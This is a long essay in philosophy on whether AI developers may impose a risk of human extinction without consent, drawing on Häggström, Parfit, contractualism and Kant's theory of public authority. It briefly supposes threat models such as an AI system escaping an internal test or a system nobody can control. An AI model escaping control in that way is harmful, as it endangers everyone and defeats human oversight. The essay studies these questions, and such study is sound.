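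Häggström was writing in August 2025, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was about to release GPT-5. He points out three differences between Altman and the taxi driver: nobody knows the probability of disaster from a new model, the stakes are vastly greater, and the driver at least asks, whereas Altman has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström thinks all three give Altman even more reason than the driver to hold back.

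The second difference is less one-sided than the other two, because a useful AI system could do far more good than saving five minutes. But large benefits don't remove the need to ask for consent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive will eventually die. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent in his paper. The omission is odd given the comparison, because a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds.

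The fact that humanity survived the release of GPT-5 doesn't answer the complaint that people never agreed to the risk. Likewise, landing safely wouldn't excuse a taxi driver who had jumped the bridge without asking the passengers.

### One refusal among eight billion

A taxi driver can ask three passengers for their consent in a few seconds. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, names scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology. A patient can refuse an operation that ten specialists recommend without stopping other patients from having theirs, but if the farmer could refuse a training run, she would be deciding for everyone.

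Like van de Poel, Häggström accepts that giving each person a veto would block large projects. But he also quotes the philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". So unless any one person can stop a project, some people will bear a risk they never agreed to.

In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post from February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working at OpenAI, responded to people who had asked him who gave such companies the right to release their models on the world. He replied that one could equally ask who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a company needs everyone's permission to disrupt society. It is a weaker reply to the farmer, because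 the printing press carried no risk of killing everyone. Cars are harder for her to dismiss as a precedent, since they do kill people who never agreed to share a road with them.

Häggström thinks the closest parallel to advanced AI may be geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Pak-Hang Wong finds it practically impossible to get explicit consent from everyone affected, and implausible to expect them all to say yes. Many of them haven't been born. Those who can answer may not understand the science, which is itself uncertain, and it is hard to call their agreement voluntary when they can't opt out. All of this applies to AI, and infants can't consent to anything, so a developer could fail to get everyone's consent even if nobody objected.

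### Risks too small to ask about

Very small risks make the problem worse. Häggström changes his example so that the driver suggests a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström wouldn't object, because he runs far larger risks whenever he crosses a street. Crossing a street even carries a larger risk of setting off a global catastrophe, as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo did in 1914.

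But 10⁻³⁰ isn't zero, and if people had to consent to every risk of death, a single pedestrian could forbid all the traffic in town. The requirement needs a threshold below which consent isn't necessary, and consent can't easily supply one. If everyone has to agree on the threshold, any one person can still block it, and if the developer chooses it, he is deciding for himself when he has to ask.

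It isn't even clear whether the threshold should measure each person's risk or the expected number of deaths. Suppose a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The farmer's own risk is small, and she probably accepts larger ones to get to market. But the expected death toll, as Häggström calculates, is 8,000 people, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. The developer might therefore be allowed to go ahead without asking under the first kind of threshold, but not under the second. Häggström gives the 8,000 serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

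This uncertainty offers little reassurance to developers who put the risk at one in ten, which is ten times the risk that the taxi passengers refused.

### The Faust parameter

Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confesses that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the risk of extinction at which someone would still let AI development continue. He adds that Aaronson also hopes AI might save us from other dangers.

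The parameter measures what someone would accept, not what he expects to happen. Aaronson has also put the chance of the classic scenario, in which an AI with alien goals wipes us out, at about 2%. In *On being wrong about AI*, he says he got that figure by taking the geometric mean of what his rationalist friends would consider sane (about 50%) and what all his other friends would (about 0.1%), so that both groups would sneer at him equally.

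Suppose three people have Faust parameters, the highest risks they would accept, of 2%, 0.1% and zero. If all three must agree, the most cautious person has a veto and the group can accept no risk. If two are enough, they can accept up to 0.1%. Among eight billion people, somebody's parameter is certainly zero, so requiring everyone to agree would rule out any risk. A developer who acts on his own parameter isn't getting consent from anyone, even if he chose the number carefully.

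Häggström also warns that the risks accumulate. If a 2% chance of extinction is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, and for each new model from every other company. If each release independently carries that risk, the chance that at least one of *n* releases kills everyone is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 18% for ten releases and 51% for 35. Keeping the total risk for 35 releases down to 2% would require limiting each release to about 0.06%.

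The 51% total assumes that the risks from each release are independent. If the releases are dangerous for a shared reason, such as a flaw in the way everyone trains models, surviving the first few is some evidence that the flaw isn't there, and the total could be well below 51%. But later models may be more dangerous than earlier ones, which could make the total higher.

Someone who agrees to one 2% risk of extinction hasn't agreed to a series of them. She might say yes to each of the 35 releases, one at a time, without accepting the combined 51% chance of extinction. To ask for her consent honestly, a developer would have to tell her how many more requests were coming, including those from other companies, and no single developer knows that.

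### Settling for a majority

Häggström responds to the veto problem by asking for less than unanimous consent. In *Full speed ahead!* he says that requiring literally everyone to agree would be "a bit much", but that it is reasonable to ask for the consent of a "solid majority of the world's population" before the most momentous action in human history. In his 2025 paper he calls for democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed, and says that neither condition is met. A public statement on superintelligence in October 2025 likewise called for "strong public buy-in".

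These proposals could give different results. Most of the leading companies are American, so an American election might settle what they may do, but the farmer would have no vote in it unless she were American. A worldwide majority vote would include her, but nobody has a way to hold one. "Buy-in" is vaguer still, since it could mean a referendum or just that the public has stopped complaining.

Geoengineering researchers have run into similar difficulties. Under the Oxford Principles, a leading set of guidelines for that field, researchers should, "wherever possible", notify and consult the people affected and "ideally" get their informed consent. Wong notes that philosophers still dispute whether a group can give consent and what would justify counting it. He also describes implied consent, which is inferred from what people do or fail to do. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has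 accepted very little, even if its developer says that using it means accepting the dangers of AI. The farmer hasn't used the chatbot at all.

Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that a refusal can lose its authority. They think it can be permissible to override people who refuse consent to solar geoengineering if those people are the main emitters behind the crisis it is meant to address. Even if that is right, it doesn't count against the farmer, because she did nothing to start the race to build AI. If anyone's refusal deserves less weight on these grounds, it is the refusal of the companies and states that started the race.

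Hansson also objects to borrowing informed consent from medicine because it only lets people accept or reject a finished proposal, when they ought to help shape the alternatives. A vote on whether to release a model would come after the company had trained it. People might have preferred a slower programme, or a narrower kind of AI that could help with disease and do little else.

### Why a poll is not consent

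Häggström ends his 2025 paper by saying that polls suggest a "silent majority", at least in the West, favors slowing the race to superintelligence. Such polls are useful evidence against a developer's claim to have public support. But a poll can't show that people have consented to the risk, even if most respondents oppose slowing down.

A pollster asks perhaps a few thousand people and estimates what the rest would say, so a poll can establish at most the hypothetical consent of those who weren't asked. Even the people who answer are usually giving an opinion rather than permission, just as someone who tells a pollster that surgeons should do more hip replacements hasn't agreed to have one.

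People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. "Should companies develop AI that could cure cancer?" and "Should companies develop AI that could kill everyone?" might describe the same system, but plenty of people would say yes to the first and no to the second. A company that asked only about the benefits wouldn't have the public's informed consent, just as a doctor who mentioned only the benefits of an operation wouldn't have the patient's.

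Another problem arises in one version of Kleingeld's dictator case. The dictator uses only prisoners who consent, because she finds this funny, and would pick the loudest protesters if she felt like it. Kleingeld thinks the dictator still uses the prisoners merely as means. A company that quotes polls when they are favourable and ignores them when they aren't treats public agreement similarly. If it took agreement seriously, it would say in advance what result would make it stop.

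### What a majority can do for the minority

Suppose the world did hold a vote, after an honest campaign, and 60% of people agreed to the gamble. About 3.2 billion people would not have agreed. On Tadros's account, each person who consents releases the developer only from a duty owed to that person. If six patients in a ward of ten agree to an operation, the surgeon may operate on those six but not on the other four, even though they were outvoted.

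A developer can't exempt the people who refuse the risk, since an AI that killed everyone would kill them too. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue that informed consent doesn't fit public goods. A city, for example, can't supply clean air only to the residents who have agreed to it. The risk of extinction is similar, because either everyone bears it or no one does. If Manson and O'Neill are right, it is a mistake to fault developers for lacking each person's informed consent, since a city that cleans its air doesn't have that either.

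But nobody has a strong complaint about breathing cleaner air without having agreed to it, whereas the farmer has a very strong complaint about a one-in-ten chance of death. The comparison shows that some collective decisions shouldn't require each person's consent, but not that a company may make those decisions for everyone else. Cities usually clean their air under lawful public authority.

A vote would still give the people who lost it a chance to persuade the others, and the winners would be taking the same risk themselves, unlike voters who put their town's waste dump in its poorest district. However, people who lose an ordinary election can try to reverse the result at the next one, which would be impossible after an extinction. If the farmer voted no and the developer may go ahead anyway, it can't be because she agreed, since she would have been asked and refused.

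## The view that it is enough if everyone could rationally agree

If the farmer votes against the gamble and loses, the developer can't claim her agreement. Derek Parfit would ask instead whether she had good enough reason to vote yes. In chapter 8 of *On What Matters* he defends the Consent Principle, according to which it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they could not rationally consent. An act can satisfy this principle even if the person affected refuses. Parfit did not apply the principle to AI, so this application is a reconstruction.

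### Why Parfit gives nobody a general veto

Kant says that the lender "cannot possibly agree" to the false promise. O'Neill and Korsgaard think this is because the borrower gives him no chance to agree. Parfit points out that people who say they can't possibly consent to a proposal usually mean that they have decisive reasons to refuse. He also notes that Kant wants other people to be able to share the agent's end. If we only had to let people choose how we treat them, we wouldn't need to ask whether they could share our ends.

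Parfit considers the principle that it is wrong to deny people the opportunity to choose how we treat them. This is too weak in one way, because we neither give nor deny a choice to people we can't contact. It would allow a developer who couldn't reach the farmer to do what he liked to her. A veto principle would close this gap by forbidding us to treat people in ways they don't consent to, or wouldn't consent to if they had the opportunity.

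But both principles would make far too many acts wrong. Parfit thinks I may be doing nothing wrong if I marry the person you love, advise a publisher against your book, or take the last life-jacket before you can reach it. And when an act affects several people whose interests conflict, there may be no option that all of them would accept, so giving each a veto would make every option wrong.

These examples show that people have no *general* veto over how others treat them, but are less convincing about serious danger. Taking the last life-jacket leaves you in a danger that already existed, whereas a developer creates a new one. The farmer could have a veto over being put in new danger without having one over publishers or weddings.

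### What a person could rationally choose

In Parfit's main example, you and a stranger called Black are trapped in slowly collapsing wreckage. Rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg.

The rescuers should clearly save Black's life rather than your leg. The Consent Principle allows this only if you could rationally agree to lose your leg. On some common views of rationality you couldn't, either because it is always irrational to accept what is worse for you, or because rationality means pursuing your own aims and your aims don't include Black's survival. Black couldn't rationally agree to die so that you could keep your leg either, so under the principle the rescuers would act wrongly whatever they did.

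Parfit therefore needs a different theory of reasons. On his theory, our reasons come from facts about what is worth caring about, not from our desires. You have strong reason to care about your own leg, but you also have reason to care about Black's life, even if you have never thought about her. He thinks we can compare such personal and impartial reasons only roughly, so we often have sufficient reason to choose either what is best for ourselves or what is best from an impartial point of view. In *On What Matters* he says that someone who must choose between saving a stranger's life and avoiding an injury to herself could rationally do either, whether she would lose one finger or both legs.

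You could therefore rationally choose to have the rescuers save either your leg or Black's life. If Black is young and can expect a good life, she could rationally choose only that they save her life. Saving her is the only act to which you could both rationally agree, so the rescuers should do it even if you beg them to save your leg.

Parfit uses "could rationally" to mean what we could rationally choose if we knew all the relevant facts. If walnuts would kill you, you have a reason not to eat them even if you don't know you're allergic. So if a customer accepts the risk from AI because she believes every model is harmless, her acceptance doesn't show that she has sufficient reason to accept it. A refusal based on a false belief also doesn't show that the person has decisive reason to refuse.

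A developer can't settle the question by looking at his own reasons either. Parfit imagines someone who could spend $200 on an evening out or give it to an aid agency to save a poor stranger from death or blindness. She may have sufficient reason to go out, but the stranger could hardly have sufficient reason to agree to it. The Consent Principle therefore seems to forbid the evening out, and Parfit concedes that the principle may be too demanding. Similarly, even if the hope of a fortune might give a developer sufficient reason to risk his own life, it gives the farmer no reason to let him risk hers.

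### Losing the leg as a means

Suppose the rescuers can save Black only by wedging your leg under a falling beam, which will crush it. They would then be using your leg, whereas in the original case they merely failed to save it. Most people would see a large moral difference between the two cases, but the Consent Principle doesn't distinguish between them. Losing your leg is no worse for you when it is used as a prop, so if you could rationally give it up in the original case, you could do so in this one.

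Parfit makes the same argument about deaths, using three cases in which we can save five people but a woman called White dies:

- A rising tide threatens White on one rock and the five on another, and we have time to take a lifeboat to only one of the rocks.
- A runaway train is heading for the five, and we can divert it into a tunnel where it will kill White.
- White is standing on a bridge above the track, and we can open a trapdoor by remote control so that she falls in front of the train and triggers its automatic brake.

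Most people think we may take the lifeboat to the five and divert the train, but may not open the trapdoor. Parfit thinks that White could rationally give up her life for the five in all three cases, and that she has no reason to prefer dying as a side effect to dying as a means. So the Consent Principle permits all three acts, even without her agreement. Parfit concludes only that if opening the trapdoor is wrong, something other than this principle must explain why.

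Parfit's ban on treating people merely as means can't explain it. On his account, people don't regard White as a mere tool if they would never treat anyone in a way that person couldn't rationally accept. He relies instead on a separate principle about harm. Robert Nozick held that people may not be sacrificed for other ends without their consent. Parfit thinks this is too strong, and asks instead whether the harm is necessary and proportionate. The American philosopher Judith Thomson wouldn't allow a killing on these grounds however many lives it saved, though she thinks one may bruise somebody's leg to save a life.

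On Parfit's view, then, a developer gains little by showing that he endangers people only as a side effect. The Consent Principle applies whether the danger is a means or a side effect, and the harm principle, as Parfit words it in his lectures, also covers harmful side effects.

### Acts that need actual consent

The philosopher Ingmar Persson suggested, as an objection to Parfit, that nobody could rationally consent to being treated in some way *without her consent*, so the Consent Principle might again give people a veto over how they are treated. The objection seems right about some acts. A rapist can't defend himself by saying that his victim could have rationally agreed to have sex with him, because she could not have rationally agreed to have sex against her will.

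In reply, Parfit revises the principle to ask whether people could rationally have given advance consent that they couldn't later withdraw. Hardly anyone could rationally give such consent to sex, because a partner's unwillingness changes the nature of the act. But before anaesthetics existed, patients could rationally tell a surgeon to carry on whatever they said during the operation, since they knew that pain would distort their judgement. You could likewise rationally tell the rescuers to go on saving Black even if you changed your mind, especially if it would be dangerous for them to stop halfway.

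Parfit also came to accept what he calls the Rights Principle, on which everyone has rights not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (IV)* (2011), a commentary on his chapter, points out that it may be hard to tell which acts require this consent. According to the commentary, Parfit adds that people can exercise the right to refuse only if they understand the relevant facts well enough, so infants can't. He also holds that present consent counts for more than past consent, and past consent for more than approval afterwards. A developer who expects future generations to thank him is relying on the weakest of the three.

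It is unclear whether this view requires getting someone's actual consent before exposing her to a serious risk of death. The rescue case might suggest that it doesn't, since the rescuers may let you lose a leg against your will. But in that case somebody will suffer a terrible loss whatever the rescuers do, and the rescuers, unlike AI developers, didn't create the danger.

Parfit's test of irrevocable consent also fits the loss of control over an AI. A company could let people withdraw their consent only while it can still switch its system off. So before the company starts, people would need sufficient reason to accept a danger they couldn't end by changing their minds later. It wouldn't be enough that they could rationally agree to try the system and see what happens.

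### Accepting the chance or accepting the death

In Parfit's rescue cases we know who will lose what, but with AI we don't, so it matters whether the farmer must be able to accept the *chance* of death or the death itself.

Philosophers have debated a similar question about contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists usually compare objections one person at a time, so they don't let many small benefits add up to outweigh one person's death. Scanlon's test differs from Parfit's, but both depend on what each person could accept, so both need an account of risk.

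Suppose an infection will deprive each of ten million people of the use of a leg. A vaccine would prevent this, but it kills one person in a million. Before the programme starts, each person has good reason to want the vaccine, because it will almost certainly save her leg and is very unlikely to kill her. Afterwards, about ten people will have died so that the others could keep the use of a leg. If Black could not rationally agree to die to save your leg, it is hard to see how the ten could rationally agree to die to save anyone else's.

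"Ex ante" contractualists judge the programme by each person's prospects beforehand, and would probably approve of it. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) develops this view and presents it as a way "to count the numbers without aggregating". The number of deaths still matters, because a vaccine that killed a thousand times as many people would give each person a thousand times the risk. But the view doesn't require adding up other people's legs to outweigh a death.

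"Ex post" contractualists look instead at how the outcomes will foreseeably affect different people, so they object on the basis of the ten deaths. Aaron James describes the difficulty in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). Contractualists who allow objections based on actual outcomes struggle to justify the risks that most public policies create, but if they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

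In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) finds that the ex ante view captures our intuitions in many cases where saving the greater number conflicts with saving the people most at risk, but he thinks it might be impossible to reconcile with all of our intuitions. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If the ten had good reason to accept the vaccine, it is unclear what complaint their families have now.

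Parfit has a reply that contractualists who compare people one at a time don't have, because on his theory of reasons people can rationally choose what is impartially best. Saving ten million people from losing the use of a leg might be impartially better than saving ten lives, in which case even the ten could rationally accept their deaths. That would justify the programme, though it would require a great sacrifice from the ten.

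### When everyone loses or nobody does

The organisers of the vaccination programme can be almost certain that some people will die for the others' benefit, even if they can't say who. Critics of the ex ante view can fairly object that it overlooks these people by treating their deaths as a small risk to everyone.

The risk of extinction has no such hidden group of losers. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills all eight billion of us, the expected number of deaths is 800 million, but the actual number will be either eight billion or zero. If everyone dies, some people may have enjoyed the benefits of AI for a few years first, but nobody will survive to enjoy the benefits that others died for.

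This removes one objection to asking only whether people could accept the chance of death, and it makes asking whether they could accept the death itself unworkable. White could rationally accept dying because her death saves the five, but the farmer's death in an extinction saves nobody, so she has no impartial reason to accept it. If people had to be able to accept every possible outcome, even the most remote chance of extinction would make an act wrong. Häggström pointed out that even crossing the street could conceivably set off a global catastrophe, so that would be forbidden too.

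Parfit's condition that people know all the relevant facts also creates a problem if those facts include what will actually happen. Everyone could then rationally agree to a system that will turn out to be safe and useful, and nobody could rationally agree to one that will kill them, so developers would have to wait for the outcome to learn whether they had acted permissibly. It makes more sense to treat the relevant facts as the evidence available now, including the chance of disaster.

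Even then, the rescue cases help developers less than they might hope. Concern for Black gives you a reason to accept the loss of your leg, but the risk of extinction falls on the farmer's children and everyone else as well as on her, so concern for others gives her a further reason to refuse it. The benefits would have to be large enough to outweigh that reason too.

### Kahn's criticism of Parfit's reading of Kant

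In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, Samuel Kahn argues that Parfit's principle has little basis in Kant. For Parfit, whether we could rationally consent to an act depends partly on the benefits and burdens of the act and its alternatives. Kahn finds no argument of this kind in Kant's ethical writings. In the *Groundwork*, Kant even suggests that a world of egoists who didn't cheat so much would be better than ours, but he still thinks we have a duty to help one another.

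Kahn also thinks that Parfit wrongly attributes to Kant the claim that we treat people as ends if we treat them only in ways to which they could rationally consent. Kant instead says this about acts whose end the other person can share. If Kahn is right, a developer could satisfy the Consent Principle and still fail to treat people as ends. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (IV)* makes the related complaint that only one of Kant's four examples mentions agreement.

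Kahn even doubts that the example is about consent. Translators usually render Kant's verb, *einstimmen*, as "agree", but Kahn thinks it is closer to "align" or "attune". He lists twenty passages in which Kant uses the word or a related one, and in most of them "consent" would be strained or make no sense. For example, Kant writes of a person's *Einstimmung* with the moral law, and a person can't consent with a law. If Kahn is right, this is a problem for O'Neill and Kleingeld as well as for Parfit. But he allows that "consent" fits a few of the passages, so we can't tell from the word alone what Kant meant about the lender.

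His other objection is that tests of rational consent are circular. To find out whether an act breaks Kant's formula, we would ask whether the other person could rationally consent to it. But consenting is itself an act, and Kant thought that acting morally is part of acting rationally. So to find out whether consenting is rational, we would need to know whether it breaks the formula.

Parfit can avoid this circle because, on his theory, you can have reason to save Black's life without first consulting Kant's formula. But this takes him further from Kant. Kahn notes that Parfit might not mind, since his main aim wasn't to interpret Kant. The Consent Principle may still be a good principle, but a developer who satisfies it can't claim on that basis alone to have satisfied Kant's formula.

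### What consent adds to the reasons

A more damaging objection is that the Consent Principle makes consent redundant. A mugger's victim has decisive reason to refuse to have her arm broken, but breaking it is presumably wrong because it injures her. The fact that she couldn't rationally agree to it seems to add nothing to the explanation.

Parfit replies that facts about rational consent can give us further reasons. He imagines a utilitarian who believes everyone could rationally consent to all and only the acts that would benefit people most. Parfit says that if this were true, we would have an additional reason to do those acts. *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* (2010), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, objects that this risks counting the same reasons twice. On the utilitarian's view, people could rationally agree to an act *because* it would benefit people most, so the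 fact that they could agree is only evidence of a reason he already has. To answer this, Parfit would have to show that acts are permissible partly because people could rationally agree to them, as Scanlon's contractualism holds. A commenter suggested that respect for persons might supply the extra reason. The blogger thought one could reasonably argue this, but was puzzled that Parfit hadn't done so in the chapter.

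The objection applies to a developer who says that everyone could rationally agree to his next model because it will cure so many diseases. Nobody has actually agreed, and his argument is just that the benefits justify the risk. If they don't, appealing to consent won't justify it either.

The Consent Principle still makes some difference, because it requires us to consider each person's reasons separately. It protects Black from having to die to save your leg, whatever you would prefer. In an extinction everyone would lose their life, so considering people separately matters mainly because some would gain much less from AI than others. A developer couldn't rely on the average benefit if the farmer would get almost nothing.

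But suppose the benefits are large enough to give even the farmer sufficient reason to accept the risk. On Parfit's theory, she may also have sufficient reason to refuse it. Unless she has a right that requires her actual consent, the principle would allow the developer to go ahead even if she refused after understanding the facts and making no mistake.

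## The view that only a shared public authority may impose the risk

Who decides whether the farmer may be put at risk matters much more in Kant's political philosophy than under Parfit's principle, which tests whether she has good enough reason to accept the risk. A developer might weigh the benefits and dangers perfectly and still have no standing to decide for her, just as a neighbour with excellent judgement can't pass laws for the street. On this view, only a public authority that acts for everyone it binds may let him endanger her. Kant set out his theory of such authority in the Doctrine of Right, the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), but applying it to AI is again a reconstruction.

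### Independence from other people's choices

Kant thought each of us is born with one right, freedom, which he defined as "independence from being constrained by another's choice", as far as this is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else (6:237). Having many options isn't enough for freedom in this sense, because a slave with an indulgent master may have many but keeps them only as long as the master allows.

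The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* explains that this part of Kant's theory concerns outward acts, whatever the agent's motives. The farmer's right is therefore the same whether a developer dreads the risk, never thinks about it, or wants to make her life better. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant says that nobody may compel him to be happy according to someone else's idea of welfare, and he calls even a kind government "the greatest conceivable despotism" if it treats its subjects as children. The same objection applies to a company that decides for humanity which dangers are worth accepting for which cures.

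In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) uses property to explain why one person's choice can't bind others. Suppose I fence off a field that nobody owns. Yesterday you could walk across it, but today you are supposed to keep out, even when I'm away. You had no part in my decision, and Kant says a unilateral will, meaning one party's choice, is not a law for anyone else (6:263). I can't solve this by asking everybody's permission, because then nobody could use anything without the consent of the whole human race.

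Kant's solution is an omnilateral will, the united will of everyone a rule binds. It authorises a general rule about how people can acquire land. Someone who acquires land under that rule acts on their own initiative but uses a power that everyone has given them. The omnilateral will can act only through institutions that make laws, enforce them and settle disputes. Kant therefore thinks that people have a duty to live under such institutions and may force one another to join.

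Kant says his argument holds "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be" (6:312), since even two perfectly good people could disagree about where a boundary runs. The argument therefore applies to a company full of conscientious people as much as to any other.

### From obligations to risks

Fencing off a field gives other people a new obligation, whereas training a dangerous model doesn't oblige the farmer to do anything. This is a real obstacle to applying the argument to AI, because Ripstein insists on the difference. The philosopher John Simmons had objected that we often change other people's situation without public authorisation, for example by buying a rare stamp that others were saving up for, or by leading a children's walk along a trail that others use for solitude. Ripstein replies that the collectors are only disappointed and have no new obligations. A developer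 could likewise say that he merely changes the world in which the farmer makes her choices, as everybody does.

But the collectors never had a right to the stamp, whereas the farmer has a right to her own body, and on Kant's view that right doesn't depend on any state. It is unclear how much danger it takes to violate it. Ripstein's more useful point here is that when people disagree about how a right applies to a case, neither may impose his judgement on the other, so they need a judge and a public standard. A developer who decides for himself that a 2% risk is acceptable is acting as judge in his own case, and so is the farmer if she insists on zero. People's consent can't easily supply a level of risk below which nobody has to ask for consent, but a legislature can set one, as it does with speed limits.

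Pallikkathayil argues more generally in *Deriving Morality from Politics* (2010) that we can't fully apply the formula of humanity until political institutions have helped settle what rights people have. She counts violating a person's rights as treating that person merely as a means, and those rights depend partly on political decisions. For example, how fast I may drive past your house without wronging you depends partly on the speed limit.

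This view is incomplete, though. Someone who fires a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger wrongs her whether or not any parliament has set a limit on risk, and a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody is close to those odds. The argument about judges is strongest for risks that reasonable people could disagree about, such as one in a million. For risks as high as some insiders estimate, a critic may conclude without any public authority that the farmer has been wronged, and may doubt that any authority could make it right to impose them.

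### A company acting alone

Ripstein points out that a private association has only the powers that its members transfer to it. A developer's staff and shareholders may risk their own money and perhaps their own lives. None of them has a right to gamble with the farmer's life, so they cannot give the company that right, however many of them vote for it. Coxon made much the same complaint when he objected to launching the gamble from a company's Slack.

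The developers' own safety policies don't meet this objection. A strict policy is better for the farmer than a lax one, but the company writes the policy, decides what it means and can rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its own in February 2026.

Kant's argument about assurance doesn't support a developer who says he can't be expected to hold back unless his rivals do, though it sounds similar. Kant says I am not obliged to leave other people's property alone unless they assure me that they will leave mine alone (6:256). If I held back while they helped themselves, I would be letting them use me as a mere means. Ripstein notes that this argument covers only acquired rights, such as property and contracts. It doesn't release anyone from the duty to respect other people's bodies.

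Kant does allow people in this position to make the others join them under common laws. He thought people who choose to stay without such laws "do wrong in the highest degree", even if they do each other no wrong by fighting. So a developer who complains about the race ought to support laws that could end it.

The companies' record on this is mixed. An opinion column by TechCentral.ie discusses OpenAI's call for international coordination alongside a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina, where the US government promoted a hands-off approach to AI regulation. Sam Altman was among the executives who took part. The column suggests that international coordination and a hands-off approach are compatible, because governments could agree on very little oversight. On Kant's view, that would leave the decision about imposing the risk with the companies. However, OpenAI called for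 mandatory national rules on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

### A company with a licence

Suppose a legislature sets a limit on the risk, an inspector checks the model and the developer gets a licence. The developer's position is then more like a licensed driver's. He still chooses to build the model, but under a rule made on behalf of everyone in his country.

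This also gives an answer to citizens who vote against the gamble and lose. Kant accepts that a whole people won't agree on every law, and settles for a majority, often of representatives. But he says that everyone must accept the principle of majority decision itself, as part of what he calls the original contract. So a citizen who loses the vote has to accept the result because she belongs to a legal order that settles such questions by voting. (Kant would have given the farmer no vote even in her own country, because he excluded women, along with anyone who depended on an employer for a living. A defender of the view today has every reason to drop this.)

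Kant calls the original contract an idea of reason that legislators use to test their laws, not a historical event. A law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it (8:297), for example if it reserves power for a hereditary class or makes some landowners pay a war levy while exempting others like them. A law that let a company endanger everyone while protecting its owners from the consequences might fail for a similar reason. *Kant Incorporated* points out that in every corporation some people use its legal powers without the liability they would face as private individuals, and argues that this threatens Kant's principle that no citizen should have greater legal rights than another.

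But the test is weaker than it sounds. Kant says a people must consider a law just if they could possibly agree to it, even if they would probably refuse when asked. For example, subjects who think a war unnecessary can't call a war tax unjust as long as everyone pays a fair share, because the war might be unavoidable for reasons they aren't in a position to judge. A government could make the same argument about AI. It might claim to know from secret intelligence that a rival is close to building something worse, and its citizens could hardly show that this was impossible.

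On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It closely resembles what Ripstein calls a purely voluntary arrangement, not a shared public authority. The members may keep the rules out of conviction, prudence or fear, but any of them can leave when its aims change. The president's signature doesn't make the accord law either. Kant thought a republic must separate the executive from the legislature, and here the head of the executive made an agreement with firms that a legislature might want to regulate.

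The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is a law that an elected parliament and the member governments passed. From August 2026 it gives the European Commission power to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, impose fines and, if necessary, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. For people in Europe this is much closer to a public authority. (The amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).)

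Its main weakness is that the Commission's powers depend on the European market. The Act largely exempts models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on sale. A system that escaped from an internal test in California would endanger Europeans even though it had never been a product in Europe. If the farmer lives outside the EU, she has no share in the Act's authority, though she may benefit from the precautions it requires.

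### What Kant says about war

A state can also take the risk itself, or push its companies to take it, to get ahead of a rival. Kant discusses something similar in a passage on war (6:345–346), where he asks what right a state has to use its subjects' property and lives in a war, or "at least to expose them to hazard and danger", as translated in Liberty Fund's *Kant believed that citizens must give their free consent via their representatives*.

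Kant says citizens must freely consent, through their representatives, to war in general and to each separate declaration of war, because they share in making the laws and are ends in themselves, not merely means. He rejects an argument that he suspects monarchs half believe. It holds that people may consume potatoes and livestock because human work makes them far more plentiful, and that a sovereign may likewise lead his subjects to war as if he were going hunting, because they are largely the state's own product. Kant says this reasoning may work for animals but not for citizens.

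This is more demanding than the test in *Theory and Practice*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it one of Kant's strongest statements that citizens must actually vote. The two passages needn't conflict, because the earlier one is about how to share the cost of a war the state is already fighting, and the later one is about whether to fight at all.

If the passage applies to AI, a government that speeds up work on superintelligence for strategic advantage needs its legislature to approve that particular risk. Neither a general budget for defence or AI research nor a speech about the importance of winning would be enough. If the next system were far more dangerous than the last, the legislature would have to vote again.

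The comparison with war has limits, however. A state uses a soldier when it conscripts her, because it demands her service, but it demands nothing from a citizen whom an AI project endangers as a side effect. When Kant mentions exposing subjects to danger, he is thinking of people whose services the state wants. The citizen would do better to object that nobody consulted her, though she is a co-legislator, than to object that the state is using her.

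It is also easier to tell when a state has declared war than when it has imposed a catastrophic risk, because a government may reach that level of risk through a series of training runs, none of which looks much worse than the one before. Kant also lets a state go to war if another state threatens it, so a government could claim that a rival's AI project is such a threat. This might justify building defences, but it's a poor argument for building a second system that nobody can control, because that system would threaten the government's own citizens too.

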